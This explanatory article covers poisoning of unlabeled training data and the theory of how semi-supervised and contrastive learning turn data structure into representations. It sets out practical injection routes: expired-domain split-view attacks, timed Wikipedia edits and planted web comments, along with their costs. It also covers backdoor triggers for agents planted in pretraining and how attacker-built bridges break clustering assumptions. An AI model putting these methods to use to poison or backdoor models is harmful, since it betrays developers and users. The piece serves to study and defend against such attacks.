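# Adversarial manipulation of unlabeled training data and its effect on what models represent

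## Unlabeled data, representations and poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change the model trained on it. Unlabeled data is training data without human-given answers, such as photographs or text copied from the web. Large image and language models now learn most of what they know from unlabeled data, much of which strangers wrote or uploaded. This raises the practical question of whether one of those strangers can steer the model, and the more theoretical question of how a model comes to represent the structure of unlabeled data.

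Developers turned to unlabeled data because labels cost money. In ordinary supervised learning, a person records the right answer for every example, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, cites an estimate of several million dollars for ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs used to develop much of computer vision. Unlabeled photographs cost little more than the bandwidth to download them.

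### How a model trains without labels

A training algorithm needs a target to push the model towards. With unlabeled data, the target has to come from the data or from the model itself, and there are three common ways to get it.

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labeled and many unlabeled examples of the same task. Suppose a wildlife group has 40 trail-camera photographs that a volunteer has labeled "fox" or "badger", and another 40,000 unlabeled ones. The model first trains on the 40. Later, it gives one of the unlabeled photographs a 97% score for "fox", and the algorithm then trains on that photograph as if the volunteer had labeled it "fox". Researchers call such a guess a pseudo-label. Methods differ in when they accept a pseudo-label (UDA waits until the model's confidence reaches 95%) and in how they use augmentation, meaning random changes such as cropping or flipping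 that should leave a picture's content intact. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures in ten classes, the method FixMatch reaches an error rate of 5%, while Carlini found that older semi-supervised methods never got below 45%.

Self-supervised learning needs no labels because it builds a task whose answer is already in the data. In contrastive learning, for example, two random crops are cut from the same photograph and recoloured. If the photograph shows a fox, one crop might contain the ears and the other the tail. The model turns each crop into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists from the same photograph closer together and lists from different photographs further apart. To do well at this over millions of photographs, the model must produce numbers that depend on what cropping and recolouring leave unchanged. The image-text model CLIP is trained in a similar way,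 but it matches a photograph with the caption that appeared beside it on a web page instead of with another crop. A caption provides some of the information a label would, but no one wrote it to teach a classifier, and no one checked it.

Language models learn by predicting the next word. If the training text contains the sentence "The vixen carried her cubs back to the den", the model sees everything up to the last word and gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training then raises the probability of "den", the word that comes next in the text. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word, so an update that raises "den" from 2% to 5% lowers the penalty from about 3.9 to about 3.0. (Real systems predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The text therefore supplies the correct answer at every position in every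 document. Developers call this first, very large stage pretraining, and they follow it with post-training, a set of much smaller stages that turn the model into an assistant or an agent.

In contrastive learning and next-word prediction, whoever supplies an example also supplies its target. In semi-supervised learning, the model produces the target based on the surrounding examples. An outsider who contributes examples can therefore influence the targets in both cases.

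### Representations and linear probes

A model's representation of an input is the list of numbers it turns that input into, and an encoder is a model, or part of a model, that produces representations. A typical representation has several hundred to several thousand numbers, which rarely mean anything to a person individually. The information is in how the lists compare with one another, so two photographs of foxes should get similar lists and a photograph of a gate a rather different one. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two lists are, is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

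People who never see the training data build products on these representations. CLIP can classify pictures without further training. It computes representations of a picture and of words such as "fox", "badger" and "apple", then returns the word whose representation is closest to the picture's. The image generator Stable Diffusion has shipped with a similar safety filter, which blocks a picture if its representation is too close to that of any concept on a forbidden list. If someone can change a picture's representation, every product that relies on that encoder can get the picture wrong.

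A linear probe is the standard quick way to find out what a representation contains. The researcher freezes the encoder, runs a modest number of labeled examples through it, and fits a weighted sum to the resulting numbers. Suppose the encoder produces only two numbers per picture, with foxes near (0.9, 0.1) and badgers near (0.2, 0.8). The probe "first number minus second number" gives about +0.8 for foxes and −0.6 for badgers, so the sign separates them. The probe can learn almost nothing complicated, so if it sorts new photographs well, the encoder must already have separated the classes. A probe's failure is weaker evidence, because the representation may contain the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. A good average score on ordinary photographs is also no evidence about how the encoder represents the specific photograph an attacker is targeting.

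### What poisoning is and what it aims at

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines data poisoning as manipulating training data so that a standard learning procedure serves the attacker's objective. Under this definition, the developer's code has no bug and has not been tampered with, and the algorithm processes the data it receives as its designers intended.

The literature distinguishes three kinds of poisoning by the attacker's aim. Targeted poisoning is meant to change the model's answer on chosen inputs, so that one particular fox photograph is classified as "badger" while everything else works as before. Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to make the model worse in general. Carlini's example is an early attack on a spam filter, where changing 1% of the training set reduced the filter's accuracy to chance. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only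 when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the model might classify any photograph with a certain small pattern in the corner as "badger". Without the pattern it behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

Authors disagree about how to classify backdoors. Carlini puts them between targeted and indiscriminate attacks, while *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, treats them as a special case of targeted poisoning because they also take effect only under a certain condition. In practice, a targeted attacker must choose the input before training, while a backdoor attacker chooses only the trigger beforehand and can decide later which inputs to add it to.

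The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, and the poison count is the number of poisoned examples. The two can give very different impressions of the same attack, since a thousand poisoned pictures among 400 million is a rate of 0.00025%. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that produce the attacker's intended result.

### Neighbouring attacks

Poisoning alters the training data, unlike some other attacks with which it is easily confused. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates them mainly by when the attacker acts. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a finished model get it wrong, such as a fox photograph with imperceptible noise added so that the model labels it "badger". Prompt injection, which NIST lists as a separate class for generative systems, plants instructions in text that a language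 model reads while it is working, such as a web page it has opened. Neither attack changes the model, so the effect ends when the noise or the web page is removed. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, so its effect remains in every copy of the model.

In a backdoor attack, the poison acts during training and the trigger acts afterwards. If the trigger is made of rare characters, the attacker still has to get it to the model, which takes something very like a prompt injection. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also tested triggers made of ordinary text that could appear on the victim's own machine. An attacker who uses one of those needs no access to the deployed system.

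Tampering with the training process is a separate kind of attack, which NIST calls model poisoning when the attacker controls the model and its parameters. It is mostly a danger in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model and send their updates to a central server, and in supply chains, where a vendor could add malicious code to a model before passing it on. An attacker in either position has far more power than one who can only post things on the internet.

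### The attacker's powers

Most work on poisoning unlabeled data assumes an attacker who can only post things. This attacker can add some unlabeled examples to the training set or alter some that are already in it. They cannot change labels, training code or parameters, and they cannot remove the clean data, which nearly always outnumbers the poison by at least a hundred to one.

Within those limits, studies differ a good deal, mainly in how much they assume the attacker knows, and an attack that needs more knowledge is less of a threat in practice. Carlini's attacker contributes less than 1% of the unlabeled set but knows the type of network, the training algorithm and some of the labeled examples. The attack leads the model to give a wrong pseudo-label to a chosen picture. Carlini justifies assuming access to labeled examples by arguing that such information can leak through an ordinary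 security breach or from a trained model. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model's design, the clean data, the training recipe or the software around the finished agent, and who can only place documents in the corpus, up to 0.1% of it.

The experiment's corpus was 100 billion tokens, so the attacker's 0.1% share came to as much as 100 million tokens, on the order of a few hundred thousand web pages. A low poison rate in an experiment doesn't show whether a real outsider could get that much text into a developer's training data, which depends on how the developer collects it.

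Checking unlabeled data by hand for poisoning mostly cancels the labor saved by not labeling it, because examining a photograph carefully enough to reject a malicious one takes roughly as much work as labeling it. Carlini bases his threat model on this point. At five seconds a picture, one person would also need nearly 280 working years to check 400 million pictures. Developers do run automatic filters over the data, but they built those filters to catch spam, gibberish and the wrong language, not well-written poisoned pages.

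### Getting data into a web-scale dataset

For years, most poisoning research assumed that the attacker's examples were already in the training set and studied the effects. This left open how an attacker could get them there, since nobody knew in advance which parts of the web a developer would scrape. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider can be certain, or nearly certain, of getting examples into a training set.

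The split-view attack exploits the way large image datasets are distributed. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million captioned images, is a list of web addresses with the captions found beside the images. LAION discarded the images after analysing them, so anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download them again. The list stays fixed, but the content at each address can change. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, someone else can buy the name and serve whatever they like at every address under it. Anyone who then downloads the dataset gets the new owner's images with the old captions.

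Across the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, the share of items on expired domains ranged from 0.09% for a collection released in 2023 to 6.48% for one from 2010. By buying such domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or of the similar COYO-700M, for about 60 dollars a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year and some of the earliest addresses had lapsed. Those domains together cost under 1,000 dollars.

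This attack matters only if people are still downloading the datasets. To check, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Using a deliberately strict definition of a download, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested whether an attacker who controls only the pictures, not the captions, could poison a model. For each of ten object classes, they took 1,000 entries of LAION-400M whose captions named the class (such as "apple") and whose pictures were hosted on domains they could have bought. In a private copy of the data, they replaced all 1,000 pictures with one unrelated picture, then trained a CLIP-style model on the whole set. For 60% of the targets, the model then classified the chosen picture as the object in the captions. A similar attempt to make Stable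 Diffusion's safety filter block harmless pictures worked for 90%. These percentages are rough, since each is based on ten pictures and there was only one training run. But they show that a poison rate of 0.00025% per target can be enough when the captions already name the class the attacker wants.

The other attack, frontrunning, suits sources where an outsider has control only briefly. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. Training sets, however, use snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and an edit that is present when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot even if it is later removed. The snapshot process goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour. Roughly a third of reversions took longer than an hour.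 From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

I would not treat that figure as a forecast, and Carlini and colleagues don't either. They worked from the public record of past edits and made none themselves. Wikipedia would presumably notice and block anyone who vandalised one article in fifteen, and the researchers acknowledge that rate limits and address bans would hinder such an attack. The figure is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets through, and it may even be too low, since an attacker could try the same article again. Smaller Wikipedias were often easier to poison. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 had higher estimates than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Language models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

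The researchers checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack. They searched two datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release, and found no malicious case. The search covered only hijacked image links, not campaigns that fill the web with slanted text.

### What has changed since 2023

The old and simple remedy for hijacked links is for the dataset's maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, so that the downloader can discard anything that doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool. LAION computed hashes in 2023 because of the poisoning study, then reused them when it reissued its largest collection as Re-LAION-5B,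 mainly to remove links to suspected child abuse material (LAION, 2024). It used the hashes both to find the illegal images and to keep altered ones out of future downloads.

Adoption of hash checks has still been patchy, and there is a decent reason for this. Websites often resize and recompress their images, and a strict check rejects the altered files. Of the 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, most of them presumably harmless. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional, and three more large datasets came out without image hashes after the first version of the study. Reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and the researchers replied that this was true of every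 large dataset of the previous decade.

Even universal adoption of hashes would not protect against pages that were poisoned before the maintainer first visited them. A hash only verifies that the user gets what the maintainer saw, so the poisoned content would pass the check.

Language model developers mostly start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it in several stages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of the text that outsiders post in website comment sections would survive this process. They scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced existing comments with their own test text in saved copies of such pages and ran the result through the open pipeline behind Dolma 3, a recent pretraining corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9%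 of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random crawled page reaches the training data.

An attacker would need to try between 700 and 800 pages for each document that gets through. Spammers work at such volumes, and some published experiments have planted a backdoor with only 250 documents. The filters did little to single out the planted text, passing 5.5% of pages that contained it and 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Advertisements also let outsiders put words on other people's pages, but they failed completely because a browser loads them after the page itself and the archive stores only the page. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a separate test, such rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds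 of false claims written in ordinary prose.

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and conclude that comments are the larger opening for attackers. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of finished documents, and an attacker would have to attempt every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, for good ethical reasons, so the estimate doesn't account for spam filters and moderators, which would lower it. It also covers only one open pipeline, and commercial laboratories may filter their own crawls more or less strictly.

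## When unlabeled data helps and when it misleads by itself

An outsider who slips photographs into an unlabeled training set directly changes only P(x), the probability of each input x appearing in the training data. A classifier needs P(y|x), the probability of each label y given that input, and unlabeled data contains no direct evidence about it. If English speakers had always used "fox" for badgers and "badger" for foxes, the 40,000 unlabeled trail-camera photographs would be the same, but the correct labels would be swapped.

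Unlabeled data helps only when P(x) and P(y|x) have some connection that a learner can use. Chapelle et al. (2006) write in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* that without this connection, semi-supervised learning will not beat learning from the labels alone and may do worse. Most methods therefore build in an assumption about the connection, although it can be hard to say which one. Chapelle et al. acknowledge this difficulty for self-training, the oldest method, which relies on pseudo-labels.

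### Four assumptions on one picture

Suppose each photograph is a point on a plane, and the points form two interlocking crescents. The upper crescent contains only foxes and runs from (−1, 0) over (0, 1) to (1, 0). The lower one contains only badgers and runs from (0, 0.5) through (1, −0.5) to (2, 0.5). Only two photographs are labeled, a fox at (−1, 0) and a badger at (1, −0.5). An unlabeled photograph at (1, 0), the right-hand tip of the fox crescent, is 0.5 from the labeled badger and 2 from the labeled fox, so a learner that goes by the nearest label mistakes it for a badger.

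The semi-supervised smoothness assumption is that two points close together in a densely populated region should have similar outputs. A chain of near neighbours connects the tip to the labeled fox through their crescent, but no such chain leads to the badger, because the gap below the tip holds almost no photographs. The cluster assumption, that points in one cluster probably share a class, also gives fox as the answer. Chapelle et al. treat it as a special case of the smoothness assumption, which also covers numerical outputs. If the learner had to predict an animal's age, for example, the age could rise gradually from one year to nine along a crescent while neighbours still had similar ages.

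Low-density separation is the assumption that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few data points, here the gap between the crescents. It is equivalent to the cluster assumption, because a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two, but it leads to different algorithms. Algorithms based on the cluster assumption find clusters and label them, while those based on low-density separation push the boundary away from the data.

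The manifold assumption is that the data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Each crescent is a curve, so one number, the distance along it, is enough to locate a photograph that the plot describes with two. With real photographs, which have thousands of pixel values, this can keep a learner from needing an impossibly large number of examples. The assumption doesn't involve labels, though. If the left half of each crescent were foxes and the right half badgers, it would still hold, but the other three assumptions would fail. It would fail if each species formed a round, filled-in blob, even though the other three would hold.

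### Two clear clusters that cut across the classes

Now suppose the two axes are brightness and how long the animal's tail looks. The cameras take colour pictures by day and infrared ones at night, so brightness falls into two groups with an empty gap between them. Apparent tail length depends on the animal's angle to the camera, so the two species overlap. If each species' apparent tail lengths follow a bell curve, with the centres two standard deviations apart, the best cutoff is halfway between the centres and is right 84% of the time.

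Foxes and badgers both come out at all hours, but 60% of daytime photographs show foxes and 60% of nighttime photographs show badgers. A learner with 40 typical labeled photographs can compare two rules. "Bright means fox" fits 24 of them and "long tail means fox" fits about 34, so the learner picks the tail rule and misclassifies about 16% of new photographs.

The learner then gets the 40,000 unlabeled photographs and applies low-density separation. The best tail cutoff lies where photographs are most crowded, while the gap between day and night is empty, so the boundary moves into that gap. The labels now only name the two sides, day as "fox" and night as "badger", and the error rises to 40%. All the photographs are genuine, and adding another million would show the gap more clearly without changing the error.

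*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, by Ben-David, Lu and Pál, uses the same pair of overlapping bell curves to show that the best cutoff can sit at the densest point of the data. It also shows that low-density separation can fail even when each class forms its own hump. In one example, half the data follow a narrow bell curve (centre 0, standard deviation 1) and half a wide one (centre 4, standard deviation 2). The wide curve's tail reaches towards the narrow one, so the emptiest point between them lies to the right of the best cutoff. The paper gives the errors as about 0.17 for the best cutoff and 0.21 for the emptiest point. Those figures match the sum of the two classes' error rates, and averaging the rates instead gives 8.5% and 10.7%. Either way, a learner that puts its cutoff at the emptiest point makes about a quarter more mistakes, and in a more extreme example it makes twice as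 many.

### Fitting the wrong model

Older semi-supervised methods often modelled each class as a cloud of points with a simple shape, such as a bell curve in several dimensions, and chose the clouds that made the data most probable. If λ is the labeled share of the data, training maximises

λ × (average of log P(x, y)) + (1 − λ) × (average of log P(x)).

When the model can describe the truth, both averages peak at the true settings, and unlabeled data helps locate that peak. Otherwise, the two peaks may be in different places. With the trail cameras, one cloud per species fits the labeled photographs best, and one cloud per lighting condition fits the unlabeled ones best. As unlabeled photographs are added, λ shrinks and the fit moves from the first solution to the second.

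Cozman et al. (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, showed that unlabeled data can raise classification error even where more labeled data would lower it. They attribute this to bias, the error from settling on the wrong answer, which more data of the same kind does not remove. Unlabeled data also reduces variance, the error from drawing an unlucky small sample. This is presumably why the same unlabeled set can improve a model with five labels and harm one with five hundred.

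### How much the theorems allow

Rigollet, in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, analyzed how much the cluster assumption helps when it holds. He defines clusters as the connected pieces of the region where P(x) is above a chosen level. He assumes that the more likely label is the same throughout a cluster, though individual labels may be noisy. His method finds the clusters from the unlabeled data, then labels each one by a majority vote of the labeled examples in it.

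If the learner knew the clusters perfectly, its excess error inside them (the error above the unavoidable minimum) would be at most 2e^(−nδ²/2), where n is the number of labels and δ is larger when clusters are bigger and their labels are more one-sided. For two equal clusters that each contain only one class, δ is 0.5, so the bound is about 1.3% with forty labels and about 0.01% with eighty. Learning from labels alone typically reduces the excess error at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, so doubling the labels at best halves it. When the learner has to estimate the clusters from m unlabeled examples, the theorem adds a term that shrinks as a power of m, and the exponential term shrinks slightly more slowly as n grows.

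The result requires solid clusters, without thread-like parts, and a definite gap between them. Someone also has to choose the density level, and Rigollet notes that choosing it from the data would use up labels and make the bounds much worse. Outside the clusters, unlabeled data doesn't improve the rate. In a survey of the theory, Mey and Loog call the cluster assumption very strong because it makes learning exponentially fast.

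Ben-David and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the learner assumes nothing about the labels. They gave their learner perfect knowledge of P(x), which is more than any real learner gets from unlabeled data, and considered rules such as a single cutoff on a line. To be 95% sure of an error below 1%, about 300 labels are enough without that knowledge and about 184 with it. The learner that knows P(x) saves labels by placing the cutoff better within the interval that the labels leave undecided. As the required confidence rises, the ratio between the two label counts approaches 2, and they prove that it goes no higher.

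This result holds even when P(x) has clear clusters. The proof relies on the fact that stretching some parts of the line and squeezing others can turn any smooth distribution into a uniform one, while a cutoff remains a cutoff. The shape of P(x) therefore cannot make the problem easier unless the learner also assumes that the labels are related to that shape.

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that something similar holds for every family of rules. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* later presented a contrary result, and the size of the gain without assumptions seems to depend on which rules the learner may choose from. Ben-David and colleagues also argued that, even under Rigollet's assumption, unlabeled data reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor equal to the number of input dimensions. That factor could still be large, since a picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours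 has 3,072 dimensions. Their comparison relies on a labels-only learner that divides the space into one cell around each of several centres. With two centres, the border is a straight line, which cannot separate two interlocking crescents. Singh et al. (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, found large classes of problems where semi-supervised learning does significantly better than learning from labels alone.

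### Whether the label causes the input

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) suggests that a developer can guess beforehand whether P(x) is related to the labels by asking whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. The paper assumes that nature's mechanisms don't depend on the distribution of their inputs, so the distribution of a cause carries no information about how the cause produces its effect. If the input x causes the label y, as when a biologist predicts from a gene sequence how a cell will splice it, then P(x) is the distribution of the cause and P(y|x) is the mechanism. More unlabeled gene sequences would then give no information about splicing.

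With handwritten digits, the label causes the input, because the writer decides to write a 7 and then draws it. The distribution of images is therefore a mixture of one distribution per digit. Unlabeled images can help find the classes, since the peaks of this mixture may correspond to them.

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the idea on results that others had published. In regression problems, where the output is a number, semi-supervised learning reduced the error on all seven datasets in which they judged the target to be a cause of the inputs. The p-value was 0.0156, the smallest their test can give with seven datasets. On nine datasets they judged to be causal, meaning that the inputs cause the target, it usually helped little (p = 0.65). Two sets of classification results showed the same pattern, but together they included only four causal datasets. The researchers sorted the datasets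 by their own judgment, though they sorted the regression datasets before analysing them, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language tasks.

A more recent paper in this line, *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025), analyses a learner that starts from a probability distribution over possible mechanisms and updates it as data arrive. Extra examples of the cause do not help this learner find the mechanism and may slow it down.

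Unlabeled data can help when the label causes the input, but this is not guaranteed. In the trail-camera task, a fox in front of the camera causes a fox photograph, so the task should suit semi-supervised learning. But the time of day also affects the photograph, and it produced the larger gap in the data.

### When training on pseudo-labels corrects them

Modern methods such as FixMatch train a model on pseudo-labels and require it to give the same answer for differently augmented versions of a picture, without measuring densities. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that a model trained this way can correct its own mistakes instead of repeating them, under a condition they call expansion.

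Two pictures count as neighbours if augmenting one can give nearly the same result as augmenting the other. Linking neighbours gives a structure closely related to the augmentation graph, which joins two augmented pictures when both can come from one original. A class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set containing at most a fraction a of its pictures has a neighbourhood that is at least c times as large as the set or covers the whole class. In a class of fox pictures, for example, this means that no small group can be cut off from the rest.

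The theorem needs two further premises. In every class, the first classifier has to mislabel less than a third of the pictures, and the expansion factor has to be above 3 for sets up to the size of those mistakes. The classes must also be nearly separate, meaning that only a small share μ of pictures can turn into something of another class through augmentation. Let c be the expansion factor, or one divided by the worst class's share of mistakes if that is smaller. Then the best classifier that fits the pseudo-labels and answers consistently on neighbours has an error of at most

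2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

If 10% of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong, the expansion factor is 6 and μ is 0.1%, the error bound is 4% plus 0.24%. With an expansion factor of 3, the first term would be 10%, the same as the original error, so the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

The proof counts how many pseudo-labels the new model contradicts. Suppose ten of 100 fox pictures have the pseudo-label "badger". If the model repeats all ten mistakes, it must also label their neighbours "badger" to be consistent. The neighbourhood holds at least 60 pictures, so the model would contradict at least 50 correct pseudo-labels. Calling the ten pictures foxes contradicts only ten pseudo-labels, so it fits them better. The argument is weaker for very small groups of mistakes. Two wrongly labelled pictures have at least 12 pictures in their neighbourhood,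 and these could include all ten wrong ones. Repeating the two mistakes would then contradict only two correct pseudo-labels, the same number that correcting them would contradict. So up to two mistakes can survive, and by a similar count the model can make up to two new ones, which gives the 4%.

Expansion is a weaker assumption than neat clustering. Wei and colleagues give an example in which two pictures of one class are typically much further apart than the centres of the two classes, and the theorem still applies. Augmentation also changes which pictures count as neighbours. Turning pictures grey and altering their brightness, for example, could make pictures of a fox by day and a fox by night neighbours, which would join the day and night clusters.

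Nobody can check expansion directly on real photographs, because the condition concerns every photograph that could occur, not just those in the training set. Wei and colleagues instead used pictures from an image generator, BigGAN. Starting from pictures that a classifier got wrong, they searched everything the generator could produce and found correctly classified pictures close by. The nearest correctly classified pictures among 100,000 generated training images were much further away. This makes the condition plausible, though a generator's pictures vary smoothly by design, which favours this result. The theorem also describes the best possible solution to an idealised training objective, and real training may not reach that solution.

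### Harm in deep networks

Deep learning researchers now mostly regard extra unlabeled data as useful. Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *Pruning the Unlabeled Data to Improve Semi-Supervised Learning*, suggest that it helps because deep networks can place inputs in a space where the cluster and manifold assumptions hold. They also found that some ordinary images make semi-supervised learning perform worse. They trained an encoder on the unlabeled images, grouped the images into pseudo-classes, fitted a simple classifier to the groups and deleted the 40% of images on which it was least confident. The remaining images formed clearer clusters.

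Removing 40% of the unlabeled images, chosen for their ambiguity, made the method FreeMatch more accurate on three standard image collections. A wide range of other methods also improved on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with three labels per class. Removing a random 40% made FreeMatch slightly worse, so the gain depended on which images were removed. Using the true labels to choose them increased the gain. These experiments compare a full unlabeled set with a pruned one, so they show that ambiguous images reduce the benefit of unlabeled data, but not that the full set was worse than having no unlabeled data.

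### What an attacker would want to break

An attacker who can add data can try to make any of these assumptions false. The gap between clusters is the obvious target, because added data can fill a gap but cannot open one. In Rigollet's setting, a region counts as part of a cluster once its density passes the chosen level, and the number of examples this takes is proportional to the region's volume. A narrow bridge between the fox crescent and the badger crescent therefore needs very few photographs. Rigollet's method trims the thinnest parts of its estimated clusters before joining the pieces, which removes some such bridges, but he designed that step to handle estimation errors, not an attacker who could make the bridge slightly thicker.

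The same bridge of pictures between two species would damage a method based on the manifold assumption, because it would shorten the distances measured through the data. It would also break the neighbour condition of Wei and colleagues if its pictures could pass for either species after augmentation. The causal argument gives no protection either. It relies on natural photographs, in which the species produces the image, but an attacker can compose an image to produce a wrong label. Carlini's attack builds this kind of bridge by placing examples between a chosen picture and another class.

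Such an attack would barely change the theorems' error bound. If poison amounting to 0.1% of the data doubles μ in the earlier example from 0.1% to 0.2%, the bound rises only from 4.24% to 4.48%. But the bound applies to the average error over all photographs, and even before the attack it allowed more than 4% of them to be misclassified. An attacker who wants one particular fox classified as a badger can therefore succeed without the error exceeding the bound.

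## How training turns data structure into representations

Wei and colleagues showed how a model can correct its pseudo-labels when augmentation connects the examples within each class. Contrastive training uses no labels or pseudo-labels, yet a linear probe on the resulting representations often separates the classes well. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) explained this in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* by proving that a contrastive loss can find the clusters of the augmentation graph.

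### The augmentation graph

The graph has one node for every augmented picture that could ever occur, so a single photograph of a fox contributes many nodes, one for each way of cropping and recolouring it. An edge joins two nodes if one photograph can produce both. The edge's weight is the probability of getting that pair by choosing a photograph at random and augmenting it twice:

w(x, x′) = average over photographs p of A(x | p) × A(x′ | p),

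where A(x | p) is the probability that augmenting photograph p gives picture x. All the weights add up to 1. A crop of a fox and a crop of a gate have a weight of almost zero, while two slightly different crops of one fox's face have a much larger one. A chain of intermediate pictures can still connect two foxes that look nothing alike.

Some pictures occur far more often than others, so HaoChen and colleagues divide the weight of each edge between x and x′ by √(w(x) × w(x′)), where w(x) is the total weight of the edges at x. The results form the normalised adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every node.

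An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per node, that multiplication by the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, which here lies between 0 and 1. Eigenvectors that give similar numbers to strongly linked nodes have eigenvalues near 1, so the top eigenvectors change mainly between clusters, where the graph has few edges. If the top k eigenvectors are the columns of a table, the k numbers in each node's row can serve as that node's representation.

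### A graph with four nodes

An invented example, not taken from HaoChen and colleagues, shows how the weights determine what a representation keeps. Suppose augmentation can produce only four pictures: a fox by day, a fox by night, a badger by day and a badger by night. Some photographs show one animal, and recolouring makes them look like day or night with equal probability. The others show a fox and a badger together, and cropping keeps either animal with equal probability without changing the lighting.

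All four nodes are equally common. Let s be the share of a node's weight that links it to itself, w the share that links it to the same animal in the other light, and c the share that links it to the other animal in the same light, so s + w + c = 1. If 80% of the photographs show a lone animal, then s = 0.5, w = 0.4 and c = 0.1.

The list that gives +1 to both fox nodes and −1 to both badger nodes is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8, because multiplying by the matrix turns each fox node's number into s + w − c = 0.8 and each badger node's into −0.8. The matrix has three other eigenvectors.

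| What the list separates | Fox day, fox night, badger day, badger night | Eigenvalue | w = 0.4, c = 0.1 | w = 0.1, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1, +1, +1, +1 | s + w + c | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Species | +1, +1, −1, −1 | s + w − c | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Light | +1, −1, +1, −1 | s − w + c | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Neither alone | +1, −1, −1, +1 | s − w − c | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(The shares cannot take just any values. Eigenvalues of this matrix are never negative, so s has to be at least w + c.)

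A two-dimensional representation keeps the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. When 80% of the photographs show a lone animal, the representation stores the species and drops the light, and a linear probe for species classifies every picture correctly. When only 20% show a lone animal, w and c swap values, and the representation stores the light and drops the species. A fox by day and a badger by day then have identical representations, so no probe can tell them apart, though a person looking at the pictures could.

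An outsider could cause this swap by adding photographs of both animals together. The two eigenvalues cross when such photographs pass half of the total, and getting there from 20% needs a poison rate above 37.5%. The attackers in the studies by Carlini and by Hu and colleagues control at most 1% of the training data. They could change what the whole representation stores only if the two eigenvalues were already nearly equal, which they are not in this example.

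### A loss that finds the eigenvectors

No computer could store the matrix for real photographs, because there are far too many possible augmented pictures. HaoChen and colleagues therefore looked for a loss that would lead to the same eigenvectors and that a network could minimise on ordinary batches.

They first approximate the matrix with a product FFᵀ, where F has a row of k numbers for every node. The entry for x and x′ in this product is the dot product of their rows, the sum of the products of matching numbers. By a classical theorem, the columns of the best F are the top k eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation.

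Next they write the row for node x as √w(x) × f(x), where f is the encoder. The squared error for one pair of nodes then multiplies out to

w(x, x′)² / (w(x) w(x′)) − 2 w(x, x′) f(x)·f(x′) + w(x) w(x′) (f(x)·f(x′))².

The part before the minus sign does not involve the encoder, so training can ignore it. In the rest, w(x, x′) is the probability of drawing the pair from one photograph, and w(x) w(x′) is the probability of drawing it from two photographs chosen independently. Summing over all pairs therefore gives two averages, which make up the spectral contrastive loss:

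L(f) = −2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))².

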